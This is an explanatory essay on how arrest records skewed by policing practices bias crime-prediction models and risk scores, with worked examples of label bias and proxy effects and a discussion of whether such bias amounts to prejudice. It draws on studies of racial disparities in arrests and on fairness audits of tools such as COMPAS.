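# Bias in AI models trained on skewed arrest records, and whether a learned bias is the model's own prejudice

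## Arrest records, the models trained on them, and the question of prejudice

Police departments, courts and parole boards in the United States and elsewhere use computer models to estimate where crime will occur or which people the police will arrest again. Developers fit these models to past records, very often arrest records. An arrest depends on what the person did, but also on where officers patrol, whom they stop and what they then decide to do. If these police practices differ between groups, a model fitted to arrests can score members of one group as more dangerous than members of another who behave the same way. Researchers generally call this bias. Whether it is also prejudice, and if so whose, is a further question, and some legal claims may depend on the answer.

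### What an arrest record contains

In the United States, the FBI gathers arrest data from local police through the National Incident-Based Reporting System. The FBI's *NIBRS User Manual* (2025) lists what an agency enters for each person arrested: the date, the type of arrest, an offence code, any weapon the person carried, and the person's age, sex and race. The entry describes an encounter with police, and only indirectly what the person has done. The type of arrest can be a summons or citation, so a person can count as an arrestee without being taken into custody. If officers arrest someone for several offences, the agency enters only the most serious. If they arrest someone for drunk driving and later find that the person took part in a robbery, the recorded arrest offence is still driving under the influence.

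Most offences never produce an arrest record. Many victims do not call the police, because they fear reprisal, think the matter too trivial or expect no help. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates from a national survey that police heard of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports that agencies cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025, by an arrest or by "exceptional means", such as the death of a known suspect.

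Multiplying the two property figures gives about 5%. For violent crime, the closest survey category excludes simple assault, as the FBI's figure does. Victims reported 60% of those crimes, and the same multiplication gives about 28%. These numbers are rough, since the survey and the police data cover different years and somewhat different offences, but they give an idea of the size of the *arrest rate per offence*, the probability that an offence leads to an arrest. Much of the subject depends on this rate, which varies with the type of offence and can also vary by place and group.

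Records of offences without a complaining victim depend even more on the police. Nobody reports the drugs in a stranger's pocket, so they go unrecorded unless an officer stops that person and finds them. For ten categories of offence, including driving under the influence, agencies send the FBI only arrests, so a drunk driver who is not arrested does not appear in the national data.

The arrest entry also does not record what happened to an adult's case afterwards, and cases are often dropped or dismissed. The Bronx DA's *Annual Case Data Report 2025*, from the prosecutor for one borough of New York City, covers 52,210 arrests. The office prosecuted 67.5% of them, but only 24.5% of those for misdemeanour fraud. Of the cases that reached an outcome that year, 74.2% ended in dismissal or in an adjournment that normally leads to dismissal. The Bronx appears to be at the high end. The legal scholar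 Alexandra Natapoff, cited by the Center for Justice Innovation (2025), puts dismissals of misdemeanour cases at between 30% and 60%, and federal prosecutors in Washington, D.C. declined just 19% of arrests in fiscal 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). A dropped charge does not prove innocence, because prosecutors also drop cases to manage their workload or to send people to treatment, as the R Street Institute's *Bail Often Blamed for Crime* notes. Still, an arrest in one city may be much weaker evidence of an offence than an arrest in another.

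Model builders can sometimes use convictions instead of arrests, but the records are incomplete. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, found that on average state databases had a final outcome for 73% of all arrests and 65% of those from the previous five years. Iowa's figure was 98% and Mississippi's 17%. When the outcome is blank, an analyst often cannot tell whether the case was dismissed or the paperwork is missing.

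### How a model is trained

Suppose a county wants to estimate which defendants will offend again within two years. Its analysts collect several thousand past cases. For each case they list *features*, which are facts known at the time of the decision, such as age, present charge and number of earlier arrests, and a *label*, which is the recorded outcome the model must predict. The label is 1 if police arrested the person again within two years and 0 if they did not.

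The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. A training program sets the weights more or less at random, uses the formula to compute a *score* between 0 and 1 for every past case, and measures how far the scores lie from the labels. A common measure is the average squared error,

error = (1/n) × Σ (label − score)²

where n is the number of cases and the sum runs over all of them. The program then nudges the weights in whatever direction makes the error smaller, and repeats this until the error stops falling. The analysts check the result on cases they had held back, and after that the formula can produce a score for a new defendant.

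Suppose 1,000 past defendants have identical features and police arrested 400 of them again. The formula must give them all the same score s, so the average squared error is 0.4(1 − s)² + 0.6s², which is smallest at s = 0.4. The trained score is therefore the share who were rearrested. If 700 of the 1,000 had in fact committed a new offence and 300 of those were not arrested for it, the score would still be 0.4, because the 300 are labelled 0.

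The county was interested in new offences, but its analysts used new arrests because that was the data they had. A recorded quantity that stands in for another is a *proxy*. Features can also be proxies. For example, a neighbourhood can stand in for race where people of different races live apart. The Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness*, a textbook chapter, gives rearrest as a standard example of how a label can bring bias into a system when police watch some groups more closely than others. *Label bias* is a gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest that differs between groups. If the gap were the same size for everyone, the scores would be too low but would not favour any group. Label bias can occur even when every officer fills in the records honestly, unlike *data poisoning*, which is deliberately altering training data to change what a model learns.

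### Three kinds of system

*Place-based forecasting* predicts where police will find crime, and commanders use it to direct patrols. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) traces the term "predictive policing" to the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles police, began working with federal officials on forecasting. In 2009, the National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven police agencies to develop models. The models build on an older idea that crime clusters in a small number of places. A typical system divides a map into small areas and ranks them by predicted crime, using past reports, arrests or both. The choice of data matters because officers make arrests where they patrol. If patrols follow the forecast and developers retrain the model on the resulting arrests, its predictions shape its own training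 data, creating a *feedback loop*.

A *risk score* estimates the chance that police will arrest a person again. Judges and parole boards consult it on bail, sentencing and release. The best-known scoring tool is COMPAS, a commercial product that does not take race as an input. A score can be a number or a category such as "high risk", and it is hard to call any single score wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains, a score of 0.7 may be accurate if seven in ten of the people who receive it reoffend, even though the other three do not. Researchers therefore test scores on groups. One test is *calibration*, which checks whether people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in every group. Another is the *false positive rate*, which is the share of people not rearrested who had been scored high risk.

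*Language models*, the programs behind chatbots, are less directly connected to arrests. Developers train them on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, so the label is the word the writer actually used. A language model may never have processed a table of arrests, but its training text includes crime reports, court opinions and online arguments about who commits crimes, and the skew in policing can reach the model through these. Its bias may be *overt*, appearing when a prompt names a group, or *covert*, appearing when the prompt only signals the group. In her 2026 entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane reports work by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made racist associations from dialect alone.

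The question of prejudice looks different for risk tools and language models, largely because a risk tool returns a number, while a language model can produce general statements about a group, reasons for them, and a denial that it is biased. An answer for one may therefore not apply to the other.

### Bias and prejudice

"Bias" has several meanings in this literature. In statistics, an estimate is biased if it is too high or too low on average, like a kitchen scale that always adds 50 grams. In discussions of fairness, "bias" often means unequal treatment, which can persist even when the data are accurate. For example, if past injustice has left one group poorer, a lender's model may rate that group's members lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this as a separate problem from error in the data. In ordinary speech, the word is usually an accusation of moral fault.

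A model could predict rearrest without systematic error for any group, which would make it statistically unbiased as a predictor of arrests. It would still be biased as a predictor of offences if the arrest rate per offence differed between groups. Neither fact would establish that anyone had done wrong.

Philosophers also disagree about whether bias is bad by definition. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson (2024) defends a neutral account, on which a bias is whatever takes a reasoner from inconclusive evidence to a definite conclusion. Human vision, for example, relies on the assumption that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on an object's shape. Learning programs need similar assumptions to generalise from old cases to new ones, so on this account every trained model is biased, and calling one biased is not a criticism. Johnson also reviews Thomas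 Kelly's rival account, which defines bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm, so that something has always gone wrong where there is bias.

*Prejudice* is narrower than *bias*. It is a negative attitude to people as members of a group, and accounts differ on whether the attitude is a belief, a feeling, a will or a pattern of conduct. The two words are easily confused. Birhane's entry defines algorithmic bias as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" performance or outcomes, which can cover both a miscalibrated score and a bigoted one.

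Johnson gives an example that separates bias from prejudice. Three evaluators reject Mary's application to study mathematics. The first has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. The second sincerely believes in equality but finds that Mary seems less suitable, for reasons that would not hold up under questioning. The third is a program trained on the records of past students who did well. All three go from "woman" to "unsuitable", and Johnson counts all three as biased, but only the first is an obvious case of prejudice.

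### Three claims that are often run together

Someone who says that a crime model is prejudiced may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that the model's outputs differ by group. It can be tested without looking inside the model, by running it on many people or places and comparing average scores, false positive rates or the share of each group above some cut-off. Choosing the right comparison is hard, because a raw difference in scores shows little by itself if conduct also differs between groups, and arrest records measure conduct badly.

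A stronger claim is that the difference comes from a stable *disposition* the model has learned, meaning a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The difference might have another source, such as a cut-off the court chose or chance variation in one small sample. The best evidence comes from changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. For example, a researcher can give a language model the same story in two dialects, many times and in many wordings, and see whether the answers shift in the same direction. For a simple risk score, reading the weights may be enough.

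However, a formula that doesn't use race gives two people with identical entries the same score, and groups score differently because their entries differ. It is therefore unclear whether a tendency to raise the score with each earlier arrest is a disposition towards a *group*. Johnson considers a fourth evaluator, who rejects Mary on test scores alone without knowing her sex. Johnson holds that even this can be gender bias, provided that unfair conditions explain both the lower scores and the evaluator's reliance on them. People who think of bias as something inside an individual will resist this view.

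The strongest claim is that the disposition is a prejudice and that it is the model's own. The evidence needed depends on what prejudice is. If it is a pattern of conduct, showing a stable disposition may be nearly enough. If it is a belief, the model would need a state that represents the group, affects many different tasks, and either responds to counter-evidence or resists it. If it requires feeling or will, it is unclear what test a machine could pass. Calling the prejudice the model's own requires further evidence, because the attitude might instead belong to the officers who made the arrests, the people who wrote the text or the company that chose the label.

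Two obvious ways to check whether a model is prejudiced are unreliable. One is to ask it. People are often unaware of their biases, and a language model's answer about itself is another product of the same training. The other is to use psychologists' tests, such as those that infer a person's hidden associations from reaction times. Birhane's entry warns that applying these tests uncritically to algorithms can mislead, because such systems differ so much from human minds. Johnson, citing joint work with Dupre, makes a related point about risk scores: a program and a judge may both label a defendant a recidivism risk, but they may not have used the same kind of reasoning.

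Someone held in jail because of a bad score suffers the same harm whether the model is itself prejudiced or only reproduces a bias in its data, but the distinction affects how we assign blame. We blame a prejudiced person for the attitude as well as its effects, but when an instrument is faulty, we blame whoever built it or kept using it. Calling a model prejudiced might therefore describe the wrong more clearly, or it might let a police department blame the model instead of itself. Birhane reports that critics make a similar complaint about the milder term "algorithmic bias", which they say already makes the harm look like an accident for which nobody is responsible.

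The difference can decide a legal case. Some rules require proof of the wrongdoer's *state of mind*, meaning a belief, desire, intention or feeling. A claim under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, for example, generally requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. If a model can't have a state of mind, the person suing has to prove that a human had the required one, and that human may have known nothing about how the scores came out. Other rules don't require this proof. *Disparate impact*, which lawyers in the UK and the EU call indirect discrimination, is unjustified disadvantage to a group from a neutral rule, whatever the motive. *Direct discrimination* in UK and EU law is less favourable treatment because of a protected characteristic such as race, and a claimant can prove it without showing that anyone meant harm.

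## How policing skews the record of who offends

Many things have to happen before an offence leads to an arrest record, and the chance of each can depend on who committed the offence, against whom and where. Researchers have measured some of these differences in the United States. Their findings for drug offences are mostly what critics of policing would expect, but those for violent offences are more surprising.

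### From an offence to an entry

Police must learn of an offence before they can record it. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes offences that are reported to the police from those that officers discover themselves. Reporting depends partly on whether people trust the police. Discovery depends on where officers patrol and how visible the conduct is, so someone who buys drugs on a street corner is more likely to be caught than someone who buys them in a friend's kitchen.

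The police must then connect the offence to a person, which is easier when the victim knows the offender. With drug possession, police usually stop someone before they know of any offence, so their choice of whom to stop determines whose offences they discover.

Next, the officer decides whether to make an arrest, issue a fine or citation, or let the person go with a warning, which usually leaves no record. Some places limit this choice, for example by requiring an arrest for violence between partners. Finally, someone records and classifies the event. An officer can enter a serious assault as a minor one.

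For any group or place, the result of all this is

recorded rate = offence rate × arrest rate per offence

where the recorded rate is the number of arrests per 1,000 people in a year and the offence rate is the number of offences per 1,000 people. The arrest rate per offence is itself a product. It is the chance that police learn of the offence, times the chance that they then identify the offender, times the chance that they then make and record an arrest. Small differences can therefore compound. If each of these three chances is 20% higher for one group than for another, its arrest rate per offence is 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73 times as high. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out.

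Suppose the records show twice as many arrests per person in group B as in group A. Group B may offend twice as often, it may offend equally often but face twice the arrest rate per offence, or the gap may reflect some of both. Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, also separates law enforcement practice from rates of offending as possible sources of racial disparity in crime data. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from arrest counts alone, so they need another measure of offending. They have mainly used surveys in which people report their own offences, surveys in which victims report what happened to them, and police files on incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

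### Drugs and other minor offences

Evidence of a racial skew is clearest for offences that officers discover themselves. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health asks people whether they have used drugs or driven drunk, and whether police have arrested them. Zilka and colleagues used the answers to estimate arrest rates for people who admitted to an offence in the past year. Among these people, Black and Hispanic men were more likely than White men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving.

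Butcher, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, compared police records with people's own reports of their marijuana use. Relative to days of use, they found large and widespread racial disparities in both recorded incidents and arrests. The gap shrank when they compared the records with days on which people bought marijuana in public, because Black respondents reported doing so more often. Some of the disparity may therefore come from where people buy the drug rather than from officers treating people differently for the same visible conduct. That explanation does not make the records a better measure of drug use. Butcher and colleagues conclude that, at the very least, enforcement tracks visible conduct more than illegal conduct, and that this falls disproportionately on Black people.

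Legalisation reduced marijuana arrests for both groups, but the relative disparity between them grew. Counties with larger disparities in marijuana enforcement also tended to have larger ones for drunkenness and drunk driving, which suggests that the cause is not specific to marijuana.

### Violent offences

Many researchers regard arrests for violence as much better data. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that these arrests could serve as an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the usual grounds for such claims. The racial make-up of people arrested for violence roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. Several studies of offences known to police have found that Black offenders are, if anything, arrested less often than White ones.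 Officers also have less discretion over whether to arrest someone for a stabbing than for possessing marijuana.

Fogliato and colleagues tested the claim on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. The reports describe the offender, usually from what a victim or witness told police, even when nobody was arrested. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and calculated the share that ended in an arrest.

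| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |

Police arrested White offenders at a higher rate than Black offenders for robbery and assault, while the differences for murder and rape were small. Police did not arrest Black offenders at a higher overall rate in any of the five categories, so the skew in these figures is the opposite of the one many people would expect. Black people were 41% of the offenders in the data but would be about 34% of those arrested, given overall arrest rates of 42% for Black offenders and 56% for White offenders.

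Most of this gap comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in Nashville. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with only 5% of those with a White offender, so Memphis's low arrest rate pulled down the statewide rate for Black offenders far more than the rate for White offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

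Police forces that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests per offence, and Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into cases of less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them find a suspect. Police forces may also differ in how they record crimes. The data don't show which explanation is right. Since most violence occurs between people of the same race, a low arrest rate for Black offenders also means that many Black victims never see their attacker arrested. Arrest data can therefore make a group look less dangerous because the police serve that group poorly.

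The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for circumstances such as weapons, injuries and the size of the police force. White offenders still had about 27% higher odds of arrest for robbery and 3% to 4% higher odds for assault, with no statistically significant difference for murder or rape. But the estimate varied with the cases included. It was generally positive (higher odds for White offenders) when the victim was White, and weaker or negative when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as *the* effect of race.

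They also describe a study by Lantz and Wenger that likewise found a lower chance of arrest for Black offenders overall. But in incidents where Black and White people offended together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. This second comparison is probably a better test of how officers treat individuals, because it compares people involved in the same incident, although such incidents may not be typical.

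Beck and Blumstein could still be right about the average. Fogliato and colleagues cite research finding that people report crimes to the police more often when the victim is Black. If more frequent reporting offsets a lower chance of arrest after a report, the two groups could have about the same arrest rate per offence. But risk scores are used on individuals in particular places, and a person in Memphis could be half as likely as a person in Nashville to get a record for the same assault.

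These results have limits. The 16 states do not include California, New York, Texas, Florida or Illinois. The files mostly count Hispanic people as White, and they leave out offences that never reached the police. Some agencies may not submit incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Some of the people arrested will also have been innocent.

The type of offence often affects the chance of arrest more than race does. In the table, the arrest rate for murder is more than two and a half times the rate for rape. Rape is therefore less likely than murder to appear on the offender's record, and sex offenders as a group will look less likely to reoffend than they are. The differences are probably larger for offences that police rarely investigate. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) cites estimates that white-collar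 crime has affected about 25% of households and 49% of businesses, compared with yearly rates of roughly 1% for violent crime and 7% for property crime. These figures use different definitions, so the comparison is loose, but fraud is clearly much rarer in police data than in reality.

### Estimating the offences nobody recorded

If the arrest rate per offence is known for a group, the relation above can be turned around:

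offences = arrests / arrest rate per offence

Suppose police make an arrest for 1 in 50 drug offences in one group and 1 in 100 in another. Two arrests then correspond to about 100 offences in the first group and 200 in the second, so people with identical arrest records may have committed quite different numbers of offences.

Zilka and colleagues used this idea to check how far arrest records distort comparisons between people. They began with court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012. They estimated the share of offences that led to arrest, by age, sex and race, from two national surveys, using the drug survey for drug offences and drunk driving and a survey of victims for property, violent and sex offences. They divided each group's arrests by this share to estimate its total offences, then subtracted the arrests to estimate how many offences went unrecorded. They then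 distributed the unrecorded offences at random among the people in each group, giving more to those with more arrests for the same type of offence.

Next, the researchers calculated four risk scores for 10,000 people. Among people of similar age, the same sex and similar arrest records, Black people's scores were higher than White people's by 0.5% to 2.8% of each score's range. When the researchers instead matched people on their estimated offences, the gap rose to between 4.5% and 11%, largely because Black people had more arrests than White people who had committed about the same offences. A check that uses only arrests misses this because it treats the two groups' records as equally complete.

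The gap grew from 1.1 to 7.1 points for a score that predicts any new arrest, and from 0.9 to 4.7 for one that predicts violent arrests. The researchers think drug and drunk-driving offences are a likely reason for the difference, which fits the evidence that policing is most uneven for those offences. But the matching covers all types of offence at once, so the study does not settle the argument over violent arrests.

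I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

The offence histories are partly simulated, and the researchers applied national arrest rates to a single county. The surveys miss people in prison and many of the very poor, and respondents may not tell the truth. No available data shows how unrecorded offences are spread among individuals, so the researchers had to assume a pattern. The gap between Black and White people persisted across the range of assumptions they tried, so its direction is more credible than its size.

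The researchers did not find a similar increase for Hispanic people, but this is weak evidence that none exists. The victim survey had too few cases to estimate separate arrest rates for Hispanic people, so the researchers used the rates for White people instead. This made the method very unlikely to detect a difference for property and violent offences.

### Records made by unlawful policing

The discussion so far has assumed that each arrest reflects a real offence. If police also arrest people who did nothing, part of the recorded rate does not depend on offending at all. In an earlier draft, Richardson and colleagues call records shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing "dirty data". The term covers planted evidence, false accusations and crime figures that police manipulated to look better. In New York, more than a hundred retired senior officers said in a survey that pressure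 to reduce crime had led some commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some precinct commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, while officers elsewhere falsified records to meet arrest quotas. The same department could therefore record too few serious crimes and too many minor ones.

Richardson and colleagues identified 13 places where police had developed or used predictive systems around the time that a court or government investigation found unlawful or biased practices. In nine of them, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform a system. The evidence in the other four was inconclusive. A draft of the paper stated that systems in the nine places appeared to have used such data. The published claim is more cautious because police departments and vendors disclose so little about what goes into their systems.

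New Orleans is one of their case studies. The US Department of Justice first investigated the city's police in 1996 and closed the case in 2004, after the force promised reforms. In 2010 the mayor invited the department back. Its *Investigation of the New Orleans Police Department* (2011) says the force judged officers by their numbers. One commander said officers were "under the gun to make arrest, arrest, arrest". Officers made nearly 60,000 arrests in 2009, about 20,000 of them on warrants from neighbouring parishes for matters such as unpaid tickets.

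Investigators read 145 randomly chosen arrest reports. A significant portion of the arrests that officers had initiated lacked a proper legal basis, even on the officer's own account. One report of a juvenile's arrest for breaking curfew did not describe what had happened. The cards that officers filled in about people they stopped had no space for the suspected crime.

In 2009 the department arrested 500 Black boys and eight White boys under 17 for serious offences. Per capita, it arrested Black boys at nearly 16 times the rate of White boys, compared with about 3 times nationally. The ratio is imprecise because so few White boys were arrested, but the US Department of Justice concluded that differences in offending could not plausibly explain the whole gap. Other offences were missing from the records because the department had misclassified large numbers of possible sexual assaults and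 failed to investigate many of them properly.

In 2012 the city began using software that Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied for free. Key officials and the public did not know about the contract. According to Richardson and colleagues, presentations by city officials show that the system used police reports, calls for service and the cards from street stops. The researchers found no sign that anyone had corrected the data after the federal findings. City documents said that the people the system linked to violence, whether as victims or perpetrators, were overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Police had disproportionately targeted the same group. Richardson and colleagues accept that this correlation could have other explanations, such as real differences in who is involved in shootings. Their evidence about the state of the records is stronger than their evidence about how much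 those records changed the system's output. The city cancelled the contract in 2018 after a public backlash.

Some vendors try to avoid this problem by excluding the offences over which police have the most discretion. PredPol, a place-based forecasting company, said it excluded drug offences and traffic citations. This probably removes some of the worst data, given the evidence on drug arrests. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion when they decide what counts as a crime and how to classify it. Police in Los Angeles, for instance, recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Calls from the public may depend less on officers, but it is unclear whether they are racially biased.

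A federal court approved a consent decree, a court-supervised settlement, for the New Orleans police on 11 January 2013 and ended it on 19 November 2025, according to the City of New Orleans' *NOPD Regulations*. The city and the federal government had jointly asked the court to end it, citing reforms to stops, searches, arrests and other areas, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Federal Court Terminates Consent Decree Regarding the New Orleans Police Department*. Such reforms can improve the records officers make afterward, but they do not correct older ones. Richardson and colleagues note in their draft that such settlements give little or no attention to what should happen to the older records.

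## How a model trained on arrests learns the skew

A model can reproduce the skew in arrest records without any mistake in its design or training. In an invented example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group commit one minor offence during the year. Police make an arrest for 15% of group A's offences and 30% of group B's. The records therefore contain 30 arrests from group A and 60 from group B, although the two groups commit the same number of offences.

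### A good fit to the wrong outcome

Suppose analysts fit a model to these records, with arrest as the label and group as the only feature. Each person's score is the share of their group that police arrested, which is 3% for A and 6% for B. Both scores are far below the true 20% chance of offending. The scores would mislead even a court that only wants to rank people by risk, because every member of B scores higher than every member of A, though both groups have the same chance of offending.

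Analysts would normally check the model on cases they had held back, but the faulty model would score best on this check because those cases come from the same police force and show the same arrest rates of 3% and 6%. Its average squared error would be about 0.0428. A model that gave everyone 4.5%, the overall arrest rate, would correctly rate the groups as equal but have a slightly larger error of 0.0430. A model that gave everyone 20%, the true chance of offending, would have by far the largest error, at 0.067.

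The test measures how well a model predicts arrests, and the first model predicts them as well as anyone could from the group alone. To find the fault, the analysts would need evidence from outside the arrest records, such as a survey of offending. Some fields rarely have this problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that in lending, the recorded outcome is a missed payment, which is exactly what the bank wants to predict.

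### What happens when developers remove race

Few developers would give a crime model the person's race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) reviewed eight tools used in US policing, bail, sentencing and parole. None took race as an input, and all used past crime in some form.

Suppose the analysts in the example replace group with neighbourhood. Neighbourhood X is home to 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and everyone else lives in neighbourhood Y. Where people live has no effect on whether they offend or whether police catch them.

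| Neighbourhood | Group A residents | Group B residents | Total arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200, with 6 arrests | 800, with 48 arrests | 54 | 5.4% |
| Y | 800, with 24 arrests | 200, with 12 arrests | 36 | 3.6% |

The average score is now 0.8 × 5.4% + 0.2 × 3.6% = 5.04% for group B, and 3.96% for group A. The gap has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 1.08 because neighbourhood only partly predicts group, so 200 members of A now get the higher score and 200 members of B get the lower one. A gap remains because most people in X belong to B.

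With two groups of equal size, as here, the remaining gap is

remaining gap = original gap × (difference in the share living in X)²

or 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 points. If 95% of B and 5% of A lived in X, the gap would be 2.43 points, and if the groups were evenly mixed it would be zero. Further features can widen it again. A model that also used school, job and earlier arrests could often tell the groups apart better than neighbourhood alone does, even though nobody had told it that groups existed.

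Yang and Dobbie describe this with a regression equation:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × (inputs unrelated to race) + β₂ × (inputs related to race) + β₃ × race + error

The *direct effect* of race is β₃, the difference in score between two people who are alike in every other input. If developers leave race out, the weight on an input related to race changes from β₂ to β₂ + β₃δ, where δ is how much the racial mix changes with that input. The added part, β₃δ, is the *proxy effect*. In the example, β₂ is zero because neighbourhood has no effect of its own, and β₃ is 3 points. B makes up 20% of residents in Y and 80% in X, so δ is 0.6. The proxy effect is therefore 1.8 points, the whole difference between the two neighbourhoods' scores.

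Usually an input has some predictive value of its own, and the proxy effect inflates it. Yang and Dobbie invent 100 defendants and predict which will miss a court date. A criminal record adds 54.1 points to the predicted risk when the model includes race and 70.7 when it doesn't. The extra 16.6 points apply to everyone with a record, but in this example eight in ten Black defendants have one, compared with three in ten White defendants.

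They then looked at 264,379 real cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013, involving Black or White men released before trial. Every input they tested, including age and the current charge, was correlated with race, so removing all the proxies would have left a developer with no inputs for making predictions.

They propose keeping race in the model while setting the weights, so that the other inputs don't absorb its effect, then entering the same average value of race for everyone when computing scores. In the example, this gives everybody 4.5%. In New York the benefit was small. Black men were 76% of the sample. If a court released the half of defendants with the lowest scores, Black men would make up 63.6% of those released under a model that used race, 69.5% under one that left it out and 70.4% under the proposed method. Most of the change came from leaving race out. Going from that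 model to the proposed method would still have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period, by the researchers' rough estimate, with 76 more missed court dates. These figures are for missed court dates, but the results for rearrest were similar.

The method works perfectly in the example only because police there treat the two groups differently within each neighbourhood. If police instead made an arrest for 30% of offences in X and 15% in Y, regardless of the offender's group, the scores would be 6% for X and 3% for Y. The average scores would be 5.4% for group B and 3.6% for group A. Neighbours from different groups would face the same chance of arrest, so race would have no direct effect and there would be no proxy effect to remove. The method would leave the 1.8-point gap unchanged, even though the groups still offend at the same rate. This matters in practice because much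 of the variation in real arrest rates is between places, as in Memphis and Nashville. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that racial bias can distort the recorded outcome, and advise developers to choose outcomes that are less prone to it.

### Label bias in formal terms

The neighbourhood model in the table gives members of both groups a score of 5.4% in X and 3.6% in Y. In both neighbourhoods, police arrest 6% of B residents and 3% of A residents. An auditor who took arrests at face value would conclude that the model overstates the risk of group A and is biased *against A*.

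To see how far such conclusions can be trusted, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, separate two outcomes. Y* is the true one, here a new offence, and Y is the recorded one, a new arrest. Each equals 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If police never arrest an innocent person, then for people in the same group with the same features

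P(Y = 1) = (1 − γ) × P(Y* = 1)

where γ is the chance that an offender escapes arrest. With one offence per offender, 1 − γ is the arrest rate per offence, so γ is 0.85 for group A and 0.70 for group B. The researchers then define

α = P(Y* = 1) − P(Y = 1)

which is the share of a group who offended without being caught. They call these people "hidden recidivists". In the example α is 17% for A and 14% for B.

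Comparisons between groups depend mostly on the difference between their values of α. To keep the algebra simple, Fogliato and colleagues treat the records of Black defendants as complete, so α is the *additional* share of hidden reoffenders among White defendants. In the example, α would be 0.03, because group A's arrest rate would have to rise by 3 points to match group B's.

Nobody can observe α, the share of White defendants who reoffend without being rearrested, so the researchers ask how large it would have to be to overturn a given finding, rather than trying to estimate it. COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, are calibrated by race when the outcome is rearrest. If these hidden reoffenders made up an extra 4% of White defendants, the scores could fail the same calibration test for reoffending, depending on which defendants they were. At 7%, the scores might fail regardless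 of which defendants they were. On a version of the test that checks each score level separately, 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough for the scores to fail if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10.

In the arrest data, White defendants have a lower false positive rate than Black defendants and a higher *false negative rate*, which is the share of rearrested people who had been scored low risk. When Fogliato and colleagues assumed an α of 0.12, which would make the true reoffending rates equal, most ways of distributing the hidden reoffenders between high and low scores made these gaps larger. This result counts against the popular explanation that the gaps are a by-product of different rearrest rates and would vanish if the groups reoffended equally often.

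Suppose a White defendant with a high score reoffended without being caught. This person appears in the records as a false positive, and correcting the error lowers the White false positive rate, which was already the lower one. If the hidden reoffender had a low score, the correction adds a false negative and raises the White false negative rate, which was already the higher one. The false positive gap can narrow only if no more than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders had high scores, and the false negative gap can narrow only if at least about 52% did. Both conditions can't hold at once, so at least one of the gaps must be wider than it appears in the arrest data.

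The accuracy of the scores is also uncertain. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 equals a coin toss. For White defendants, it is about 0.69 when reoffending is measured by rearrest. If α is 0.12, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

The second case, from Pennsylvania, resembles the odd audit of the neighbourhood model. A state commission had built a risk tool that seemed to overestimate White offenders' risk. Fogliato and colleagues built a similar tool from the same data and found the same pattern. An α of 0.03 could fully explain it. In the test by score level, the pattern could be explained if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. If that is what happened, lowering White offenders' scores to correct the tool would add a bias against Black offenders.

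These results show how fragile the usual tests are, but not that α actually has any of these values. The most dramatic results also depend on the hidden reoffenders having particular scores. The researchers assume that White offenders more often escape arrest, which is well supported for drug offences. For robbery and assault, police data suggest the opposite, so the correction might have to run the other way for a tool that predicts violent rearrest.

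### Errors in the features, and small samples

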